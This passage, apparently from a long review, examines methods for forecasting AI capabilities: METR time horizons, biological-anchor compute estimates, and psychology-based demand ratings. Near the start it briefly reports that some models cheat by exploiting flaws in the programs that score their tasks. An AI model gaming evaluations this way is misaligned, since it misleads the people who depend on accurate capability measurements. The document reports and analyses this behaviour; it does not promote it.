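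The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its old task suite with the January one, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new suite is better, but a forecaster who had relied on the old one would have expected slower progress.

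Some models cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that scores a task instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Counting these runs as failures gives a shorter horizon, and so a lower point on the curve, than counting them as successes. Neither choice separates performance from competence, as Firestone distinguishes them, because neither shows whether the model could have done the task honestly. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026, the result depended so much on this choice that METR did not consider the figures robust.

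The same proportional increase in human time may also raise a task's difficulty for machines by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the machines. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm. A system therefore needs to improve much less to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

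Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units like a thermometer's, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" lack a proper scale. This is a good reason to distrust talk of exponential intelligence, but it matters less for forecasting when AI will be able to do a particular kind of eight-hour programming task, because that forecast needs only the point where the curve reaches eight hours.

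METR responded to some of these problems in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon for programming did not indicate how far behind the models would be on these tasks.

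### From tests to work

An AI system with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to do a programmer's job for a day. METR timed professionals who were new to each task, and it compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who has worked on a project for years knows its history, its code and what colleagues expect. METR mentions tacit knowledge as part of this difference.

The tests are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. In the tests, a computer scores every task, the system never has to coordinate with anyone, resources are rarely limited, and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when assessors judged the work as a whole.

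Companies have begun to publish figures that show the gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI and Google data on how often AI succeeds at real tasks set by their own staff, and estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert on it may work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

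Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and he inferred his benchmark figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Employees also choose which tasks to give an AI system, so the tasks may not be typical of their work. But these problems would have to be severe to remove a gap of this size.

A constant gap between tests and real work would only delay the forecast. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the tests by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the tests implied. If he is right, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast, and forecasters will need a separate curve for real work. They could build one without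 psychology, but they would need people who know the work to decide what counts as success.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's method requires no theory of the mind, but it depends on facts about people because its unit is human working time. Its logistic curve resembles those in *item-response theory*, which psychologists and educational researchers developed to analyse exams. In that theory, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. METR uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

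This assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines, which Moravec's paradox gives good reason to doubt. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus considers the premise flawed. Enthusiasts had extrapolated from the graph that AI would soon handle most messy tasks that take people more than an hour. Marcus responds with the well-known example of language models failing to count the r's in "strawberry", which a child can do in seconds.

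Within software, the time a task takes people predicts AI success on average but not task by task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. Human time therefore misses much of what makes a task hard for a machine, and predicting success on a single new task takes more information.

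The assumption is weaker still across different kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore can't predict dates for law or nursing directly from the programming curve.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If the group is twice as fast as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons are half as long as they should be, but the doubling time stays the same. The trend is wrong only if the bias changes with the length of the task. That could happen with METR's suite, because the times for short tasks come from timing people, while most of the times for long tasks are estimates.

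For some jobs, human time isn't a useful measure. A first psychiatric interview might last an hour whether a trainee or an expert conducts it, but the expert's interview is better because they ask about the right things. A forecaster would therefore learn almost nothing from hearing that an AI system has "a one-hour horizon" in psychiatry. They would need a scale of quality, like the one the psychiatrists supplied in the study by Schmidgall and colleagues.

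### When the pace changes

Extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue at the same rate. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that progress there had sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their finding that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted about half the progress that followed.

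METR attributes most of the change to Anthropic's staff using AI in their research. It is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

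The forecast depends heavily on what caused the change. If better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, then even the new line is too shallow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". If money caused the change, progress may slow when spending does. Choosing between these forecasts requires knowing how AI companies do research and what limits it, and understanding human minds helps little with that.

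In a smaller case, a trend failed within months, and there is no agreed explanation. Researchers measured how well models answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, they predicted that the time horizon for such answers could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the new OpenAI model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks, but even its lower end exceeded the forecast for 2028.

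### Tasks that no curve covers yet

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only for tasks that machines can already do to some extent. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thinks this makes extrapolation systematically too cautious. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that machines can already do at a basic level. But he expects most of the economic gains from AI to come from tasks that it can't do yet, which forecasters leave out when they extend existing trends.

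In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers can do only what a programmer can specify. Shortly afterwards, networks that learn from examples became dominant. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It omitted programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which seemed central by 2025.

Erdil's most detailed example is a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024. Acemoglu started from estimates that language models could affect about 20% of American work, measured by wages, and that automation would pay for itself in 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. He assumed AI would cut the total cost of these tasks by about 15%, which raises productivity on them by about 17.6%. The economy would then gain about 0.8% over ten years, close to Acemoglu's published figure of 0.7%. Erdil finds this reasonable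 for better versions of existing language models, but he rejects the assumption that the 20% will stay the same for a decade.

In these examples, Frey and Osborne, Ng and Acemoglu each described the AI of their time and assumed that the range of tasks it could do would stay roughly the same. METR's trend doesn't require that assumption. Since none of the examples is a fitted curve that went wrong, they are weaker evidence against extrapolating trends than against treating the tasks in today's benchmarks as a complete list of what AI could do.

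For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil would estimate difficulty from the available training data, the cost of giving a system feedback, and the computation that the human brain uses. Only the third requires knowledge of minds, as does his use of Moravec's paradox to predict the order in which AI will become able to do these tasks. Evolution had little time to make people good at scientific reasoning, so he expects machines to overtake them there sooner than in perception and movement. Models designed poor evaluations for METR, which is early evidence against the strongest version of this prediction because deciding what to test is part of science, but it doesn't show how long the weakness will last.

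Sceptics draw the opposite lesson from the same gap in the evidence. They call it a first-step fallacy to infer from rising scores on well-specified programming tasks that a system will eventually choose good research questions, because that might take a new idea. Second Thoughts gives the example of a forecaster in 2013, who could have extended the curve for speech recognition to estimate the scores for 2015, but would have found nothing in it to suggest that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

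That example supports the sceptics' claim about curves but not the conclusion that new abilities are far away. Reading comprehension did improve rapidly, and so did most of the abilities missing from Ng's table. This record makes it reasonable to expect more surprises, although it doesn't show which abilities will come next or when. When a task has no curve, a forecaster should be less certain both that the ability will come soon and that it is far away.

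Such gaps can also close quickly. Once researchers can score a task and some system scores above zero, a few years of results may be enough to fit a trend. There aren't yet enough results for psychiatric interviews. Schmidgall and colleagues scored one trained agent and the model it started from, on a scale that no one has yet applied to a series of models, so forecasters have no trend from which to predict how good such agents will be in 2030.

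## Whether brain science improves estimates of when AI will match people

When a task has no past trend to extend, forecasters need another way to judge how soon AI will be able to do it. Several have used the human brain as a point of comparison, because it is the one known system that can do everything people can do. They estimate how much computing the brain does, then predict when computers will match it. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP per second measures speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a computation, such as training a language model.

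### From the retina to a date

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec used brain science to estimate when AI would match people. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, because scientists understood it better than the rest of the brain. He judged that a computer would need about a billion (10⁹) calculations per second to detect edges and movement as the retina does. He multiplied this by 10,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10¹³ calculations per second. From the trend in hardware, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, by about 2010. AI had not reached human level by then, although supercomputers had reached the speed he predicted.

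The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on the connections between nerve cells instead. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a speed he expected a $1,000 computer to reach in 2023. Both men knew that a fast computer would also need the right software. Moravec thought that a lack of computing power was holding AI back, and Kurzweil later devoted a chapter of a book to the software.

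### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives a much more cautious estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked what computing speed would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can do. This is easier than finding the minimum, because studying the brain can show that a certain speed is enough without showing whether a lower one would also work.

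The method he trusts most counts signals. Nerve cells, or neurons, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith assumes that a model only has to reproduce the signals each cell sends, so it can leave out most of what happens inside the cell. The calculation has three steps:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
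2. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to work out the effect of each arrival. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated.
3. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

He thinks this range probably also covers learning and the process that determines whether a neuron fires. The brain has other ways of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, but most are slower or less precise, and he doubts that they add much. Neuroscience clearly improves the estimate here, because Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second at each connection look far too high if the connection carries at most about one spike per second.

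Carlsmith's second method starts with the computing power a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. For instance, an image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. To scale this up, Carlsmith makes what he calls "very made-up" guesses about how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how far the classifier falls short of people.

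A third method uses the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the same power could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain may not erase bits the way computers do, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

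| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, per second |
|---|---|
| Counting spikes at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations |
| Scaling up neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Scaling up an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Energy limit | Probably below 7 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The two retina estimates differ so much partly because the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do up to 10¹⁴, so by his central estimate ten such chips were already fast enough. But nobody knew how to build a human-level AI with them, and Carlsmith warned that his estimate didn't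 mean anyone soon would.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked only how fast a computer must be to run a human-level mind. An AI system also has to learn, and training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built on Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. She called a model transformative if it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as matching people at everything.

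Nobody knows how much computation "trained" the human brain, so Cotra used six interpretations, which she called anchors. Epoch AI summarises them in a guide to her report.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as fast as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
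| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after anything up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Genome | As fast as the brain, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

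Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. A *parameter* is one of the adjustable numbers inside a network. The *horizon*, which is different from METR's time horizon, is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. It could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, and measuring the brain's speed more accurately wouldn't have narrowed that range.

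She turned these estimates into dates by projecting three trends. After 2025, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The estimates and trends together gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

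### The simplest anchor, worked through

Anyone can redo the basic lifetime calculation with Carlsmith's central estimate. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about a third of the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Google's PaLM in 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the lifetime figure, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times. Both GPT-4 and Grok 4 could do many things better than most people, but neither matched people in every area.

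A wrong figure for the brain's speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the lifetime figure becomes 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 still used five times as much. His estimate may still be right, because he asked how much computation would be enough with the right software. The comparison does show that developers had no way to train a machine that used computation as well as a child's brain does. A child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, and learns from far less language. One reader commented on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that a brain can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, whereas a developer can collect more text. The brain may therefore be a poor guide to the best mix of model size and training data for a machine.

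Cotra didn't expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough. According to Epoch AI, her starting figure for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁷ FLOP, and she raised the median to 10²⁸. Grok 4 used about a twentieth of that median. She raised the figure partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because the lower figure implied a substantial chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative. She based the increase on her knowledge of technology and markets, and she could not have worked out how large it should be from more neuroscience.

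### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks that estimates based on the brain's computation cannot predict when AI will match people. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he points out that the brain consumes about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

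On his account, the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge

Forecasters have a graph of computing power but not of knowledge about how to build AI. That knowledge mostly accumulates, so the computing power needed to match people should keep falling, and an estimate of it based on present methods will tend to be too high.

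Yudkowsky also uses neuroscience. Most neurons can't fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain has to use billions of slow parts at once for work that a chip could sometimes do more efficiently as a fast sequence of steps. He is confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. Facts about the brain can support that claim about what is possible, but they don't show when such a designer will exist.

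Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method. He defended it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) as a way to limit the range of plausible dates without picking one. Training a single enormous model with 2020 methods is a crude way to get transformative AI. A better way would bring it sooner, so the cost of the crude way gives a rough upper limit on the date.

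This is a sound reason to do the calculation, but even 10⁴¹ FLOP might be too low for an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that evolution took place in a whole world, and that simulating a suitable environment could take far more computation than storing text for a language model. The upper limit also doesn't help set a lower one, which matters more to anyone worried that AI will come soon.

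### What went wrong with the date

By 2026, Cotra's median of 2050 looked late to many AI forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which had nothing to do with the brain. He reports that she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

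With spending and hardware included, the model implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with the 10.7-fold growth that Alexander takes from later data. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, developers needed 10¹¹ times the roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP that GPT-3 used in 2020. Reaching that amount would take about 20 years at the slower rate, which gives 2040, or about 11 years at the faster rate, which gives 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth to slow. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of her model, it gave 2030.

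By the same arithmetic, a better brain estimate could have helped only a little. If the true requirement is ten times what a forecaster assumed, the predicted date moves later by about two years at the slower rate and one at the faster. Alexander also reports that the forecast barely changes if its only anchor is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

Alexander sees the corrected date as a success for the method because it is close to what many forecasters now expect. This is weak support because those forecasters could be wrong and 2030 hasn't come yet. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised the model, replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation required.

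Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, and right that advances in knowledge would be the hard part to predict. But he expected new approaches that no adjustment for better algorithms could capture. Alexander argues that none has appeared so far, and that progress has come mainly from more computation and measurable gains in efficiency.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra brought her median estimate for transformative AI forward to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more hopeful about training with short horizons, and seen faster progress than she expected. None of these reasons was a new finding about the brain. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she calls METR's time horizons the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

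### Copying a brain

*Whole brain emulation* is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Forecasters need neuroscience to judge when this will be possible, because the difficulty depends on which details the model must include. The scan can be fairly coarse if spikes and synapses are enough, but if the chemistry inside each cell matters, the scan has to capture that too and the simulation needs far more computing power.

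Brain emulation may not require much psychology. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they understood its parts and how those parts interact.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. A map shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how they affect each other's activity. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A forecaster could extend the trend in map sizes to estimate when scientists will map a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, but the worm's case suggests that a working simulation could take decades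 longer.

### From brain mechanisms to missing abilities

Some forecasters instead use neuroscience to identify something the brain does that language models don't, and predict that the models will fail at whatever depends on it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes a detailed argument of this kind. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The larger one includes the cortex, starts out with almost no useful knowledge and learns throughout life. The smaller one, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies inborn drives that steer what the larger one learns.

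Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating what people have written. Once training ends, using a model doesn't normally change its parameters. Working on a problem for a year changes a person's brain, while a model can only use its notes. He therefore doubts that language models will be able to develop a new science over years without people, and expects a different kind of AI, which learns more like the brain, to do that.

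One case from neurology suggests that brain science may help forecasters. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of each temporal lobe from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison couldn't form lasting memories of new facts or events. He still did well on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation, but he never lived independently again. A forecaster who knew of his case might expect a model with fixed parameters to do well on short tests and badly in a job that lasts for months.

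The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the inference that a machine lacking a brain mechanism must also lack the ability it supports. Molaison's case shows what people can't do without that part of the brain, but a machine might do it another way. AI systems can write notes and search them much faster than a person with amnesia could, and the best ones already complete software tasks that take people more than a working day. This doesn't refute Byrnes's claim, which is about years of original work, but it shows how hard it is to say where notes stop being enough. To support a forecast, he needs evidence that such work requires the brain's kind of learning, and studying brains can't provide that by itself.

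It is also unclear how well anyone understands the brain's mechanisms. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated computer chip. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods did not reveal how the chip organised its processing. The brain is much harder to observe and alter, so forecasters who argue from it should expect some of their premises to be wrong.

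### Building AI and predicting it

The engineers who borrowed ideas from the visual cortex for image networks could build a network and see whether it worked, without knowing whether machines could also see in other ways. A forecaster can't test an idea about the brain so easily. Even if the idea is correct, the forecaster has to judge whether developers will use it, how long that will take and whether some other method will work first.

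Knowledge of both the brain and machine learning is useful when a discovery about the brain is about to become a new AI method. Someone who understood the discovery early could foresee progress that would surprise a person extrapolating from past trends. But they would also need to know enough about machine learning to see that the method would work on real computers. Hubel and Wiesel could not have known from their work on cats that, decades later, image networks would need large collections of labelled photographs and fast graphics chips to succeed.

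## Whether human psychology predicts how AI will do on new tasks

Most people already use informal psychology to predict what AI can do. A person who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add, so people who see a machine solve one expect it to add too. Some researchers have tried to replace such guesses with measurement. They take the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, rate how much of each a task requires, and compare these ratings with what a machine can do.

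### What people expect after seeing an answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing whether a question was answered correctly and then judging where else the answerer would succeed. The examples covered 79 tasks from two large collections of test questions. These judgments were regular enough for language-processing software to predict them. Vafa and colleagues call this regularity the *human generalization function*.

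The models' abilities didn't follow the pattern people expected. When mistakes were heavily penalized, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. Suppose, for example, that a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9, so a model has to be right more than 90% of the time to be worth using. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people trust it with only 100 easy questions. It gets 95 right and earns 50 points. A stronger model impresses people, so they give it 500 questions. It gets 440 right, or 88%, and loses 100 points.

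Also in 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that questions people find easy are easier for language models too, but the models still made mistakes on even the easiest questions. Larger models with more training in following instructions declined fewer questions than earlier models. They gave more answers that sounded sensible but were wrong, and people checking the answers often missed the errors.

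Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. The studies show how everyday expectations go wrong, but not how often this happens with 2026 models.

### Human difficulty as a guide to machine difficulty

More recent studies have tested the assumption behind these expectations, that people and machines find the same things hard. Whether it holds depends on the task.

In reading, what is difficult for language models is fairly similar to what is difficult for people. A *garden-path sentence*, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", leads readers to misinterpret it at first. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports that the larger a model was, the more closely its order of difficulty for such sentences matched people's. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that this was also mostly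 true across seven types of sentence. The main exception was garden-path sentences, which were harder for the models than the other types.

In spelling puzzles, language models can miss words that most people find. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), about 83% of people found the word "loll" and 84% found "illicit", but the models missed each word more than 98% of the time. Both words have a doubled consonant, which the models may overlook because they process text in chunks that often contain several letters. The models also seemed to agree more with one another than with people about which puzzles were hard, although the two comparisons used different measures.

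*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which pools the results of studies on marking short answers, finds no reliable link between how much human markers disagree about an answer and how much trouble a model has marking it. Teachers might expect a link, but human markers tend to disagree because an answer is ambiguous or the marking rules are vague, while models more often make mistakes because of children's spelling or the wording of the instructions they are given.

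How hard people find problems can also roughly predict which ones a model will do better on, without showing how hard a problem has to be before the model fails. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human attempts had succeeded. Models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that were solved in all three human attempts and 17.8% of those that were solved in none. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that were solved in none of the human attempts. The researchers examined these cases and found no single cause.

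Knowing that people find a task hard gives a forecaster some evidence that it will be hard for current models too, at least for reading tasks. But that evidence is of little use for predicting how the best models will do, and it can be badly misleading when a model receives the problem in a different form than people do.

### Rating what a task demands

Psychologists who test people usually look for more than a general sense of difficulty. They separate abilities such as reasoning and verbal comprehension, because someone can be good at one and poor at another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, applied this idea to language models, and Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Nature* under the same title. Their method has four steps:

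1. Write a set of scales for the demands a question can make.
2. Rate every question in a large collection on every scale.
3. Give the questions to a model and find out how high a demand it can meet on each scale. The results form its *ability profile*.
4. Train a program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly.

Eleven of the 18 scales rate mental abilities, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and *mind modelling*, which means working out what other people believe, want and feel. Five rate knowledge of different fields, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The other two rate atypicality, which is how unlikely the task is to have appeared before, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to finish the task.

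Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, and its instructions include three sample questions for each level. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

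GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings, because rating them by hand would have been expensive. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

For the third step, 15 language models answered the questions. To measure a model's ability, Zhou and colleagues selected the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that ability, and calculated how often the model succeeded at each level of that demand. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these success rates, much as METR does for task length, and defined the ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge.

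That model answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If the test contained many more of the hardest questions, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The profile is meant to measure competence rather than performance on one particular mix of questions.

### A four-ability example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. For illustration, the table below labels the abilities quantitative reasoning, mind modelling, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning. The question could then be a short, simply worded story, like the one about Sally, that requires a good grasp of what each character believes.

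One of their formulas turns the gap between an ability *a* and a demand *d* into a chance of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

| | Ability | Demand | Chance of meeting this demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Mind modelling | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Verbal comprehension | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 0 | 88% |

According to its profile, the system will probably fail because it can read the story but can't keep track of what the characters believe. Making it better at arithmetic wouldn't help. Raising its mind modelling from 2 to 4 would raise its chance of meeting the task's mind-modelling demand from 12% to 50%.

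How to combine the four chances into one prediction is less obvious. If success requires meeting every demand, the weakest ability largely decides the result. But when Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of average on all the scales, the best one gave extra weight to the low values without letting them decide everything. Their main predictor is a *random forest*, a program that combines many simple decision trees. It doesn't need a preset formula because it learns how the demands interact from the questions a model has already answered. It also uses a nineteenth rating, unguessability, which is high for an open question and lower for a multiple-choice one.

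### How well the ratings predict success

Predictors are scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the predictor assigned a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A predictor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Using the model's average benchmark score as the predictor also gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same chance of success.

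Zhou and colleagues compared the demand ratings with two alternatives. One was a small language model, fine-tuned (trained further) on the questions and on which of them each AI system had answered correctly. The other used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the words in a question. They tested all three methods on questions from familiar benchmarks, then on tasks and finally whole benchmarks that had been left out of the training.

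| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

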